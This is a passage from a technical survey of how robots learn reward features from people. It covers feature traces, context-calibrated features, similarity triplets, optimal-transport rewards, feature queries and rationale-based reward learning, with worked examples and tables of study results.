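Suppose closeness to the laptop totals 6 along the planned trajectory and 2 along the corrected one. With α = 0.1, the new feature's weight moves from 0 to −0.4, and the robot starts to avoid the laptop. (The published formula has a minus sign, which is correct when the weights are costs.) The robot changes only the weight of the feature that the push altered most, which is the new one after teaching, so that the same push doesn't also teach it to prefer longer paths.

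### How well people can teach features

Bobu and colleagues tried the method on a real arm with seven joints. They chose six features:

- height above the table
- the tilt of the cup
- closeness to a laptop
- closeness to a laptop in a position absent from the training data
- closeness to a person, which reaches further in front of the person than to the sides
- the two-object feature described above

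Someone who knew how the algorithm worked gave 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the moved laptop and the two objects. The researchers trained networks on random subsets of these traces and compared them with the true formulas at 10,000 states across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace.

The table and laptop features were good after four traces. With more traces, errors generally fell and the results depended less on which traces the network received. The two-object feature had roughly the right shape but lacked finer detail.

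Correlated inputs seem to be the reason. The network recovered the detail when it received only the nine coordinates of the hand and the two objects, instead of all 27 position coordinates. The full description of the arm and the scene has 97 numbers, including the rotation of every joint, and many of them change together when the arm moves. Given all 97, the network often relied on the wrong ones. Cutting the list to 36 still left the features for the person and the moved laptop noticeably worse, so the researchers trained on positions and rotations separately. With traces, people don't have to write a formula for the feature, but in these experiments an engineer still had to decide which measurements it could depend on.

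The researchers also tried to automate that decision. They briefly trained one network on positions and another on rotations, each with half the traces, and kept whichever better predicted the other half. This method picked the right inputs about 85 per cent of the time, but the feature got worse when it picked the wrong ones. Like any held-out test, it can also fail when the inputs change together. If a person always turns the cup in the same way while moving it, positions and rotations will both predict the remaining traces. As an alternative, the researchers suggest asking the person which inputs are relevant.

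Twelve people who had not used the method before then taught the table, laptop and person features, giving ten traces for each feature. Because of the pandemic, they used a mouse to drag a simulated arm. The errors of their features were much closer to the expert's than to those of an untrained network. The difference from the expert was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but with only twelve people a real difference could easily be missed. Participants said they could think of suitable traces but found the mouse frustrating. All of them had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach, so the study does not show whether people can work out for themselves what a robot is missing and then teach it.

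### Whether better features give better rewards

The researchers compared their method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward directly from the raw state. This baseline received more recorded states in total because its demonstrations were about twice as long as the traces. When only one feature was missing, it also received the features the robot already had.

| What people taught | Who taught the features | Accuracy of the reward, compared with the baseline |
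|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Expert, real arm | Better with any amount of data |
| One missing feature | Novices, simulated arm | Better |
| One to three features from scratch | Expert, real arm | Better overall, but the baseline caught up when only height mattered |
| One to three features from scratch | Novices, simulated arm | No reliable difference |

With one feature missing, the baseline learned roughly where the laptop or the person was, but not how to weigh that against the other feature. More demonstrations did not steadily improve it. Robots that used the taught feature also planned better routes between 100 random start and goal pairs.

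The advantage disappeared when novices' features had to make up the whole reward, probably because errors accumulate. If one feature is missing, the others are exact formulas and only the new one is noisy, but a reward built from scratch contains the noise of every feature. The comparison also put the novices at a disadvantage, since the baseline learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. However, it favoured the taught features because the true reward was always a weighted sum of the features people were asked to teach. An owner's actual preferences may not have such a simple form.

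The evidence is therefore strongest for adding one feature to a list that is already good. A robot would still need a way to reject a badly taught feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest checking whether the enlarged list now explains the owner's push, and whether the owner accepts a picture of the feature or of the behaviour it produces, but they have not tested either check.

A better interface might help novices. Traces are also awkward to give on a real arm, because they begin with the robot where nobody wants it, such as right in front of someone's face. Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2024), in *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*, let people give traces to a virtual arm through a headset. They repeated the table, laptop and person features with a different robot, training on ten traces at a time. Errors were about the same as with traces on the physical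 arm, except for the laptop, where they were lower. The headset displayed a translucent column above the laptop, which made it easier to start in the right place when the hand was high up. The researchers gave all the traces themselves, so the experiment does not show whether novices would do better with a headset than with a mouse.

### What traces cannot easily teach

To give a feature trace, the person has to know what the feature is and be able to lower its value by moving the robot. Bobu and colleagues mention that comfort may be too abstract for this. Someone who dislikes how a robot moves but can't say which aspect is wrong has no feature to trace. Slowing down near objects is easy to name, but it is harder to think of traces that cover it well.

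Features that change abruptly cause a different problem. Suppose a cup is either over the table or not, and a trace has three states on each side of the edge. Nine of its 15 ordered pairs cross the edge and are correct. The other six compare states with the same true value. The definition of a trace allows such ties, but the ordering loss still trains the network to give the earlier state a higher value. More traces from the same person would repeat the error, although crossing the edge at different points would weaken it.

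Simple labels are better suited to such features, because a person can say "yes" or "no" about a single state. But a network may need thousands of labels, especially if its input comes from a camera. Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, used a simulator to reduce the number of labels people had to give. They wanted a robot to recognise spatial concepts such as "near", "above" and "upright" in point clouds, the sets of points that a depth camera records on the surfaces of objects. The simulator also provides the exact position and size of every object. The method first learns the concept from these few numbers, using several hundred human labels. This simple version then labels 80,000 random simulated scenes, and a larger network learns from those labels to recognise the concept in point clouds alone.

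The researchers tested nine concepts with simulated answers. After 500 labels, the final network was right at least 80 per cent of the time in most cases. Networks trained directly on point clouds with the same number of labels reached about 70 per cent on three simple concepts and did no better than chance on the other six, which depend on the shapes of objects. The researchers estimate that an expert could give 500 labels in ten minutes.

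The choice of questions made a large difference. Random scenes contained few positive examples of most concepts; one object is rarely above another, for instance. Letting the simulated person arrange the scenes solved this, but a real expert takes about five times as long to arrange a scene as to label one. Letting the program choose the scenes also worked well, particularly when it mixed random scenes with ones it was unsure about and with slightly altered copies of the rarer kind of example. Asking three general questions, such as whether object size matters, let the learner discard irrelevant measurements and sped up learning for all nine concepts.

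Randomly flipping up to about a tenth of the labels did limited damage, but real people's mistakes may be less random. For example, someone who consistently judges nearness from one side of the table would teach a biased concept. The 80,000 automatic labels would then repeat that bias, because the second network learns only from the first network's answers.

### Features that matter only in some contexts

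The owner may want the arm to avoid the laptop only when it is carrying an open cup. An ordinary trace cannot express this, because moving the arm does not change whether the cup is open. Ngui and colleagues' 2026 work on environment edits addresses this partly by giving the network more information. One of their models receives each object's type, its attributes, such as "open", "fragile" or "hot", and the hand's position relative to it, along with the attributes of whatever the robot is carrying. Because positions are relative, moving the laptop to the left has the same effect as moving the hand to the right, and a feature for the laptop still applies when the laptop is moved. However, an engineer has to choose these relations and fill in the attributes by hand.

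They also introduce "no preference" traces, along which the feature should stay constant. They gave ordinary traces with an open cup and an equal number of no-preference traces with a closed one. Bobu and colleagues' original method does not use attributes, so it learned the same feature for both cups. Two new models, which compute the relations between objects inside the network, had almost no error for the closed cup.

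A lid is either on or off, but many conditions change gradually. A robot can pass over a cold stove, should keep some distance from a warm one, and should stay well away from a hot one. A fixed weight on distance from the stove cannot capture this. If the feature runs from 0 to 1 and has weight θ, moving from 0.2 to 0.8 is always worth 0.6θ, whatever the temperature. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, keep the weight fixed and change the feature instead. They replace each φᵢ(s) with a calibrated feature

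φ′ᵢ(s) = gᵢ(φᵢ(s), s)

where gᵢ is a network that takes in the original feature and the whole state. When the stove is off, φ′ should be the same at every distance, so moving away earns nothing. When it is hot, φ′ should rise with distance. The weights still express how much the person cares about safety compared with speed, and the robot can reuse the calibrated feature for someone who weighs these differently.

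To train gᵢ, the robot shows a person two states and asks in which one it better respects a named feature. The person can also say there is no difference. These ties teach the network where the feature's value should stay the same, and training gives them ten times the weight of other answers. The network has to learn which of the 23 numbers describing the state matter, so nobody has to tell the robot that temperature is the relevant condition.

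The researchers tested this in three simulated tasks with simulated answers. They compared it with networks that learn a shared set of features from general preferences, for 1, 10, 25 or 50 rewards at once. All methods received the same number of teaching questions and then learned new rewards from a few comparisons. Calibrated features improved accuracy by up to 15 per cent after five to ten comparisons, and needed a tenth as many comparisons to match the other methods' accuracy. The gains were largest when context affected only one feature and all 100 teaching questions were about it, which assumes the person knows which feature to ask about. They were smaller when context affected all three features.

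In one study, twelve people taught a robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. After only 25 questions, they rated the calibrated features as closer to their own preferences than the original ones. Ratings rose again at 50 questions and then levelled off. The participants judged displays of the features rather than a robot's behaviour. A single calibrated feature would not have suited everyone, because for distance from a person, six participants shared a general pattern and the other six described five different ones.

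The method needs a base feature that people can understand, and random pairs of states can leave out the cases that matter. In the simulations, some calibrated features still varied with distance when the stove was off or the cup was empty, though they should have been flat. With a full cup, the laptop feature should have been low everywhere except at the outer edge of the sampled positions, but the network didn't learn the change there. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest borrowing from feature traces to address this, since a trace provides many comparisons within one context.

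## Learning features from judgments of similarity

Feature traces don't help people who can tell that two robot movements are alike but can't list what the movements have in common. *SIRL* (Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning; Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses similarity judgments to teach all the features at once. In each similarity query, a person sees three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike.

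The method assumes that people overlook differences that don't matter to them. Two routes for the coffee cup may go round opposite sides of the table and still seem alike, because both stay clear of the laptop and keep the cup level. People's judgments of similarity also shouldn't depend on what they currently want. Someone with a full mug wants the arm far from the laptop, while someone with a single espresso may want it close, to leave the rest of the table free. Distance to the laptop matters to both. A robot could therefore learn one set of features from many people and then a separate reward for each person.

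### From three trajectories to a reward

A neural network φ turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. The distance between two trajectories is the squared distance between their embeddings, d(τ₁, τ₂) = ‖φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂)‖². Suppose the person picks P and Q as most alike and leaves out N. With P as the reference point, or anchor, the triplet loss is

L(P, Q, N) = max(d(P, Q) − d(P, N) + α, 0)

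It is zero once P is closer to Q than to N by at least the margin α. The person did not single out P or Q, so the method adds the same loss with Q as the anchor. Here is an example with α = 1 and embeddings of a single number:

| Case | φ(P) | φ(Q) | φ(N) | Loss, P as anchor | Loss, Q as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N is far away | 0 | 1 | 3 | max(1 − 9 + 1, 0) = 0 | max(1 − 4 + 1, 0) = 0 |
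| N is too close to Q | 0 | 1 | 2 | max(1 − 4 + 1, 0) = 0 | max(1 − 1 + 1, 0) = 1 |
| After one training step | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case the embedding already agrees with the person, so nothing moves. In the second, Q is as close to N as it is to P, which the loss with P as anchor misses. The gradient of the other loss is −2 for P, 4 for Q and −2 for N, and a step of 0.1 against it gives the last row. (Real training changes the network's weights, so it moves other trajectories too.)

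If trajectories P and Q pass on opposite sides of the table, training the network to give them similar representations teaches it to ignore the side. The network can learn to ignore only cues that vary separately from the features people care about, so it can't learn to distinguish the laptop from a desk mat that is always under it.

After training the embedding, the researchers freeze it and fit a small reward network on top for each person, using ordinary preference comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model. The embedding is hard to interpret because the triplet loss depends only on distances. Rotating all the embeddings leaves the loss unchanged, so no single dimension has to represent the laptop.

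### Results with simulated people

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method in two simulated worlds. GridRobot is a five-by-five grid with two obstacles and a laptop, where 19 numbers describe a trajectory. JacoRobot is a seven-jointed arm at a table with a laptop and a person, where a trajectory takes 2,037 numbers, 97 for each of 21 states. In each world, a simulated person judged similarity by four true features. The arm's features were height above the table, the tilt of the hand, distance from the laptop and distance from the person.

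The researchers compared the similarity embedding with three alternatives. A variational autoencoder learns without human input by compressing trajectories into a few numbers and reconstructing them. Preference-trained embeddings come from the early layers of networks that predict the choices of one, 10 or 50 simulated people. A random embedding comes from a network with untrained weights. The similarity and preference methods were trained on equal numbers of answers, ranging from 100 to 1,000.

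One test measured how well a linear formula could recover the four true features from each frozen embedding. Another used each embedding to learn 20 new rewards from 10 to 190 comparisons, and checked the rewards on held-out comparisons. With enough similarity judgments, the similarity embedding did best on both tests in both worlds. For the arm, 100 judgments were too few to give better rewards than the alternatives. The autoencoder did about as well as the other alternatives on the grid but much worse on the arm, where the measurements are numerous and correlated. It keeps whatever helps reconstruct a trajectory, whether or not people care about it.

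Surprisingly, the random embedding often beat the preference-trained ones. Bobu and colleagues suggest that preference training picks up features that merely correlate with the choices in its data, and that learning a wrong bias is worse than learning none, as with a random network. The researchers also let every embedding except the similarity one keep changing while the reward trained, which improved the random embedding's results.

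The preference-trained embeddings had other disadvantages. The single simulated person weighed all four features equally, so a network could predict that person's choices from the features' sum without representing each one. Using more people gives more varied evidence but fewer answers from each person. Splitting 1,000 answers among 50 people leaves only 20 each, and on the grid the resulting embedding was worse than random at recovering the features. Similarity queries avoid this trade-off because they don't depend on any one person's reward.

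### Ten people answer the queries

The researchers then recruited ten people, most of them with a technical background, to judge the simulated arm's trajectories. They removed the human figure and explained the two remaining features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Each participant answered 100 similarity queries, then received a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that the arm should stay above, and answered 100 preference comparisons. The researchers trained one embedding on all 1,000 similarity answers.

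The embedding learned from similarity judgments had about half the error of a random embedding in recovering the two features (p < 0.0001). Rewards built on it also predicted participants' choices better (p = 0.025), but the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. The improvement was almost the same when the researchers left out a participant's own similarity answers and trained on the other nine people's, which suggests that people can share the work of teaching features.

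Some participants found that trajectories looked more or less alike depending on the viewpoint, because the screen showed a three-dimensional scene in two dimensions. Others struggled to answer when one pair matched in height and another in distance from the laptop. Response times varied between queries, and the researchers suggest using these times to decide how much to trust an answer.

Learning from similarity judgments can also require many answers. According to *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025), placing n items in d dimensions from random triplets takes on the order of n·d·log n answers, and its experiments used about 2,500 for 46 items in two dimensions. This estimate doesn't apply directly to a network that can generalise to new trajectories. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) provides an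 algorithm for the simpler case in which a linear transformation of the measurements gives the person's sense of distance, and recovers that transformation from noisy triplet answers.

### From similarity to preference in camera images

Many robots work from camera images, which contain far more numbers than a list of positions. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts with a vision network already trained on photographs, gives it a new last layer that outputs 32 numbers per image, and trains only that layer on triplets.

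The method also changes the question, so that the person ranks three videos from best to worst. It takes the best video, i, as the anchor and assumes that i is more similar to the second, j, than to the worst, k. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with −d(i, j) and −d(i, k) in place of the two rewards.

Optimal transport matches the frames of two videos so that the total difference between the matched frames' embeddings is as small as possible, and the distance d is that total.

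The same matching provides the reward. The robot's video is matched with an expert demonstration, and frame t earns

r(t) = − Σ c(φ(oₜ), φ(o⁺ₛ)) μ(t, s)

where the sum runs over the expert's frames s, c is the difference between two embeddings, and μ(t, s) is the weight that the matching places on that pair of frames. Suppose each video has two frames, each with half the weight. The robot's frames have embeddings of 0 and 3, and the expert's 0 and 2. Matching 0 with 0 and 3 with 2 costs ½·0 + ½·1 = 0.5, and the alternative costs 2.5. The robot's frames therefore earn 0 and −0.5. Nobody has to train a separate reward network, but the embedding has to be good. If it encoded the background, the robot would earn reward for a matching background.

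In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 triplets ranked by a simulated person, the arm succeeded about 70 per cent of the time, as it did with the true reward. With 25 triplets, it succeeded about 45 per cent of the time. The alternatives, including a reward learned directly from the same rankings and several other vision networks that used the same matching, did not get much above 10 per cent. The comparison with the other networks is fairer, because they also used the ten expert demonstrations and the direct method did not.

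One of those networks learned without human input, by aligning frames from the same stage of different videos. Its embedding measured progress, so it rewarded the arm for pushing a single object towards the goal. In a simpler simulation where only progress mattered, this kind of training eventually worked about as well as training on the triplets. Self-supervised features can therefore be good enough when the person's preference happens to match what the training captures.

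Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, moved to a real arm and real rankings. They note that collecting 200 rankings for one task takes about a day. Instead, they trained the embedding on 20 and used the resulting reward to generate 200 artificial rankings, which they used to adjust a policy that had learned from demonstrations. The user wanted the arm to lift a cup by its handle, place a fork gently by its handle, and hold a bag of chips by its edges. These are the shares of 15 test layouts in which the user approved of the arm's behaviour:

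| Task | Before adjustment | Direct reward, 20 rankings | Direct reward, 60 rankings | Aligned features, 20 rankings | 100 rankings by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Chips | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The gain over a reward learned directly from the same 20 rankings is large in all three tasks. The last two columns differ by only one to three layouts, too few to say which is better.

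Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) had much less success with triplets in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*. They used simulated rankings of good and bad videos from robots of several shapes, and based the reward on plain distance from a goal image's embedding. On a new robot shape, this reward ordered 67 per cent of trajectory pairs correctly, compared with 85 per cent for a reward learned directly from 5,000 preferences, even though the triplet method had more training data. They suspect that the poor result came from either the mixed-quality videos or the use of plain distance instead of optimal transport, but they did not test which.

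### Fewer questions, or none about features

Later work has tried to reduce the effort of answering. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, noticed that people already sort behaviours when they customise a robot. In their study, 25 people chose videos, sounds and head movements for a small wheeled robot, trying out some options and ignoring others. The researchers formed triplets from two tried options and one ignored option, or the reverse, and applied the same two-way loss. Each exploratory action took about 9 seconds, compared with 27 for an explicit query.

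In a test on rankings from 42 other people, features trained with these triplets made the best predictions for videos and sounds, ahead of autoencoders and large pretrained networks. For head movements, a random network tied for first place. The triplets are easy to collect but crude, since a person may ignore two sounds for different reasons and the loss still pulls them together.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes embeddings from a video network trained on clips of everyday human activity, without asking people about features. It then uses optimal transport to spread about ten preference labels to thousands of unlabelled pairs. On four simulated manipulation tasks, average success rose from 31.0 per cent with the labels alone to 67.6 per cent. A real robot arm lifted a banana in eight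 of ten attempts, compared with five when it learned from the labels alone.

The method also remained successful when the researchers changed the lighting, textures or background in the unlabelled videos. But these changes did not predict which behaviour was better, so the test doesn't show whether the method would avoid a spurious cue such as the mat. Luu and colleagues warn that biases in the video network may carry over to the reward.

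### What a similarity judgment measures

The main objection to similarity queries is that people's answers may reflect the preferences and correlated cues that the queries are meant to exclude. Suppose trajectory A passes close to the laptop with the cup upright, B passes close with the cup tilted, and C stays far away with the cup upright. A matches B in distance and C in tilt. Someone worried about the laptop may pair A with B, and the loss then pulls their embeddings together even though the two trajectories differ only in tilt. Enough such answers would remove tilt from the embedding, although the same person may care about tilt later. The participants who struggled to weigh height against distance faced this kind of choice, and those whose answers changed with the viewpoint were responding to a cue irrelevant to the task.

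Psychologists have long known that similarity depends on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts that Tversky rejected distance-based theories of similarity in 1977, partly because people may judge A to be more like B than B is like A, an asymmetry that no embedding distance can reproduce. However, Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances fit people's judgments very well if the weight of each dimension can change with the context. This offers some support for learning shared features first and fitting the weights later, but the triplet loss itself uses one fixed distance for every answer.

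Bobu and colleagues reply that a reward for one task may leave out features that matter in others, while a person judging similarity draws on all the tasks they have in mind. Their study could not test this, because they told participants which features to consider. They concede that the queries are hard to answer when several important features change at once. They suggest, but have not tried, basing later queries on the robot's current estimate of the features. Tian and colleagues avoid the problem by openly asking for preferences. But their embedding is not trained to keep features that don't affect the current preference, so it may not suit another person, or the same person on another day.

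An owner who can name both tilt and the laptop can tell the robot about them directly, without having to choose between them in a similarity query. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a language model to turn spoken corrections into changes to the robot's list of features.

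## Asking people which features matter and why

An owner who knows that the laptop matters can tell the robot, and the robot can also ask. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) distinguishes three kinds of question. In a label query, the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was right. In a demonstration query, the robot moves its arm to a starting position and asks the person to show the rest. In a feature query, the robot asks a general question about one aspect of the task, such as whether the cup has to stay upright.

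People learning a task mostly ask feature queries, which are questions about whether a feature matters, has to have a certain value or could have a different one. Cakmak and Thomaz showed twelve people two videos of each of four made-up tasks with coloured blocks, discs and bins, and let them ask anything except what the tasks were for. Each person asked about 41 questions on average, and 82 per cent of the questions were feature queries. More than half of the feature queries came with a gesture or action, such as trying out several grips while asking whether the grip mattered.

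In a second experiment, eighteen people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink, and the robot asked two scripted questions about each skill. Thirteen people ranked the feature queries as the smartest. People took about 7 seconds to answer a feature query, or 4 seconds if those who needed the question repeated are excluded, compared with 24 seconds to give a new demonstration. Label queries took 3 seconds to answer, but the robot needed longer to ask them because it had to perform the whole movement. The robot asked feature queries only about the soft drink, so the ranking may partly reflect the task. A yes or no answer was also sometimes too simple. One participant couldn't say whether the robot may pour from different heights, because "it depended".

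### What a feature answer adds to a comparison

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added a feature query to every preference comparison. The person chooses between two trajectories of a simulated car and then says which feature was most responsible for the choice. The researchers treat this answer as noisy, like the choice itself:

P(f) = exp(β|θ_f Δ_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β|θᵢ Δᵢ|)

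Here Δ_f is the difference between the two trajectories in feature f, while θ_f and β are the feature's weight and the person's consistency, as before. The person is most likely to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. (One of the published formulas takes the absolute value of Δ_f alone, which would make a strongly disliked feature the least likely answer. The version above matches the one they fitted to people's answers.)

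A comparison gives at most one bit of information. Basu and colleagues used seven driving features, so a feature answer could add up to log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. A feature answer can also separate two features that always move together. In the desk mat example, trajectories A and B differ by 2 units on both features, so comparing them gives information only about the sum of the two weights. If the owner is asked which feature mattered, with β = 1, they name the laptop with probability 0.88 under the laptop reward, with weights (1, 0), and 0.12 under the mat reward, with weights (0, 1). One such answer favours the laptop reward over the mat reward by 7.4 to 1, and two answers favour it by 55 to 1.

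The answer leaves one error undetected, because knowing which feature matters most doesn't show that the others have no weight. The weights (3, −2), which reward the arm for approaching the mat, also give a probability of 0.88, since the laptop's contribution is still 2 units larger than the mat's.

In a small pilot study, people's choices were also more consistent when a feature query came with the comparison. The fitted β for comparisons was 5.65 with feature queries and 1.6 without them. This difference may come from the pairs people compared rather than from the feature query itself. To make the feature answers more useful, the algorithm chose pairs that differed in only a few features, and such pairs are probably easier to compare.

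Ten people then answered 20 queries of each kind. The researchers learned a reward from each set and showed participants the resulting driving in ten test scenes. Participants preferred the driving learned with feature queries 74 per cent of the time. However, feature queries took more effort to answer, since each contained two questions.

People can also be unsure which feature mattered most. In simulations with one set of true weights, letting users answer "I don't know" raised the probability the learner assigned to those weights from 0.012 to 0.016. But the probability fell to 0.003 when the algorithm took these answers into account when choosing its questions. Basu and colleagues suspect that their rule for selecting informative questions works badly with this more realistic model of the user.

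### Learning from what people leave out

To remove the mat from the reward, the learner needs information that the mat doesn't matter. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gets this information from what people don't mention. Its main example is a forager choosing between mushrooms that differ in features such as colour, shape and smell.

The method first asks for a preference on each feature as well as an overall choice: do you prefer mushroom A or B, and do you prefer the colour of A or of B? It trains the reward on both kinds of answer:

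L = (1 − w)·L_examples + w·L_features

L_examples is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. L_features applies the same formula to one feature at a time, using only that feature's contribution to the reward. The laptop's owner would say that B's distance from the laptop is better, which is direct evidence about the reward weight on that feature. If the owner has no preference about distance from the mat, L_features has no term for that answer. The researchers found that weighting the two losses equally, with w = 0.5, worked best.

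The second part of the method deals with such indifference. The person describes which features were important for the choice, and the learner infers that the rest were irrelevant. This is a pragmatic inference, like a listener's assumption that a speaker would have mentioned anything important. The learner then swaps the values of unmentioned features between the two examples and assumes that the person's choice stays the same. Suppose someone prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) because of the first number, which might be the amount of poison in a mushroom. The learner adds a pair in which (0, 2) is preferred to (10, 1). With k unmentioned features there are up to 2ᵏ − 1 such swaps, so a description that names one feature out of six can produce 31 extra pairs.

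In the laptop example, A is (1, 1) and B is (3, 3), where the first number is distance from the laptop and the second is distance from the mat. If the owner prefers B and mentions only the laptop, the swap produces A′ = (1, 3) and B′ = (3, 1), with B′ preferred. They differ by (2, −2), a direction the original comparison gave no information about. Adding this pair raises the determinant of the matrix of feature differences from 0 to 64, so the data can now determine both weights. Whatever the laptop's weight, the two pairs together fit best when the mat's weight is zero, which also rules out the weights (3, −2).

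The swapped pair is physically impossible while the laptop sits at the centre of the mat, but a reward that takes two numbers can still score it, so nobody has to move the laptop. If the reward took camera images instead, someone would have to produce a convincing picture of the swapped scene. Peng and colleagues note a similar difficulty with text, where it is hard to swap the toxicity of two passages without changing anything else.

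The first test of the method used simulated users who answered perfectly. Each mushroom had six features, and the true reward depended on one, three or all six. The full method needed the fewest examples to learn an accurate reward, especially when only one feature mattered. Per-feature preferences and swapping also helped when used separately.

Next they used real descriptions of flight preferences from an earlier study, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". The language model GPT-4 turned each description into a relevance mask, a list of ones and zeros marking which of eight features mattered. The full method still learned faster than one that used comparisons alone.

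### What the extra questions cost

In a user study, 36 people answered 30 mushroom queries each. Twelve gave only overall choices, twelve also compared individual features, and twelve did both and described the important features in words. The rewards learned from their answers showed the same pattern as in the simulations. The researchers also tested whether the extra questions took more effort than overall choices alone:

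| Difference from overall choices alone | With feature comparisons | With feature comparisons and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Harder to describe preferences | Yes (p = 0.02) | Not significant (p = 0.43) |
| More frustrating | Yes (p = 0.01) | Not significant (p = 0.19) |
| Took longer | Yes (p = 0.03) | Not significant (p = 0.41) |

Peng and colleagues conclude that describing what matters is more natural than giving feedback on every feature. But the people who wrote descriptions also compared every feature, so they had more to do than the other group, yet the other group found the task harder. With twelve people in each group, the result may come from differences between the people.

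The study also gave participants the reward function. They learned to read it, calculated how tasty each mushroom was, and based their answers on the result. The study therefore shows that people can report preferences they are given, but not that they know their own.

### When silence does not mean indifference

People often leave a feature out of their explanation because it was the same in both options. Suppose both trajectories keep the cup level, and the owner picks the one further from the laptop and mentions only the laptop. If the robot inferred that tilt never matters, it could generate pairs in which the preferred trajectory spills the coffee. Peng and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the unmentioned features are irrelevant in this comparison and for these values. Here, their method swaps the tilts of the two trajectories, which has no effect because they are equal.

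This precaution fails when the values differ slightly. If one trajectory tilts the cup two degrees more, the owner may still mention only the laptop, because it mattered far more. Swapping the tilts then pushes the weight on tilt towards zero. Basu and colleagues ask users only for the most responsible feature, so silence about the others can't count as indifference there either.

Some preferences also don't break down into features. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but has no view about bounciness, colour or size. If asked about each feature, this person would either have no answer or make one up.

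### Using a reason as a direction

Both methods so far need a list of features that people can understand. ReCouPLe, from Hwang and colleagues' 2026 work with swapped cube colours, instead uses a rationale, such as "the cube is larger". T5, a language model kept fixed during training, turns the rationale into a vector ψ and the task description into a vector θ. A trainable network turns each trajectory τ into a vector φ(τ) of the same length, and the reward is the dot product φ(τ)·θ.

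The method treats ψ as a direction and splits the trajectory embedding into a part along it and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ. The training objective favors an r∥ that explains the person's choice and an r⊥ that does not.

In the paper's example, an arm should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every training comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue. For a two-dimensional version, let ψ = (2, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6), and suppose the network initially puts size in the first coordinate and colour in the second. The trajectory that picks up the large red box has φ = (1, 2). Then φ·ψ = 2 and ‖ψ‖² = 4, so φ∥ = ½(2, 0) = (1, 0) and φ⊥ = (0, 2). The two parts of the reward are θ·φ∥ = 0.8 and θ·φ⊥ = 1.2.

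| Stage | Box picked up | φ | r∥ | r⊥ | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Large red | (1, 2) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Before training | Small blue | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training | Large red | (2.5, 5) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| After training | Small blue | (0, 5) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Before training, the reward ranks the training pair correctly but relies more on colour than on size. If the colours are swapped, the large blue box has φ = (1, 0) and earns 0.8, while the small red one has φ = (0, 2) and earns 1.2, so the robot picks the wrong box. After training, the second coordinate no longer depends on colour, so the large box earns 5 and the small one earns 3 whatever their colours.

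Three losses produce this change. The reason loss is the Bradley-Terry loss computed from r∥ alone, and it falls from 0.37 to 0.13 in the example. The consistency loss restricts r⊥ and comes in two versions. The equality version, ReCouPLe-EC, penalises any difference in r⊥ between the two trajectories:

L_eq = (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))²

This falls from 1.44 to 0. The inequality version, ReCouPLe-IC, only asks that the difference in r∥ be larger than the difference in r⊥. If the person prefers A, and Δ∥ and Δ⊥ are A's advantages over B in the two parts, its loss is

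L_ineq = −log[exp(Δ∥) / (exp(Δ∥) + exp(Δ⊥))] + L_BT

where L_BT is the usual loss on the total reward. This version suits comparisons in which the trajectories also differ in legitimate ways that the reason leaves out.

The third loss, the ratio regulariser, stops the whole reward from collapsing onto the reason:

L_ratio = max(0, |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥| + ε) − α)

The small number ε prevents division by zero. With α = 0.4, the large red box gets no penalty after training, because r∥ makes up exactly 2/5 of the total. The remaining 3 units are the same for both boxes and could represent something the task always requires, such as lifting a box at all.

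The losses do not guarantee that the first coordinate represents size. T5 has no access to the boxes, so ψ contains no information about what "larger" looks like to the trajectory network. In the training scenes, a network that encoded redness along ψ would produce exactly the same numbers as one that encoded size. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, training on several tasks together separated the two. The larger cube was red in the picking and pulling tasks and blue in the placing and pushing tasks, but the reason was the same in all of them. Size could therefore explain every choice along one shared direction, while colour alone could not.

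### Results with generated reasons

The first tests used numerical inputs instead of camera images, with 1,000 comparisons per task. These are the accuracies of the equality version after the researchers swapped the colours:

| Task | One task, no reasons | Two tasks, no reasons | Two tasks, reasons on a quarter of pairs | Two tasks, reasons on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 0.540 | 0.600 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
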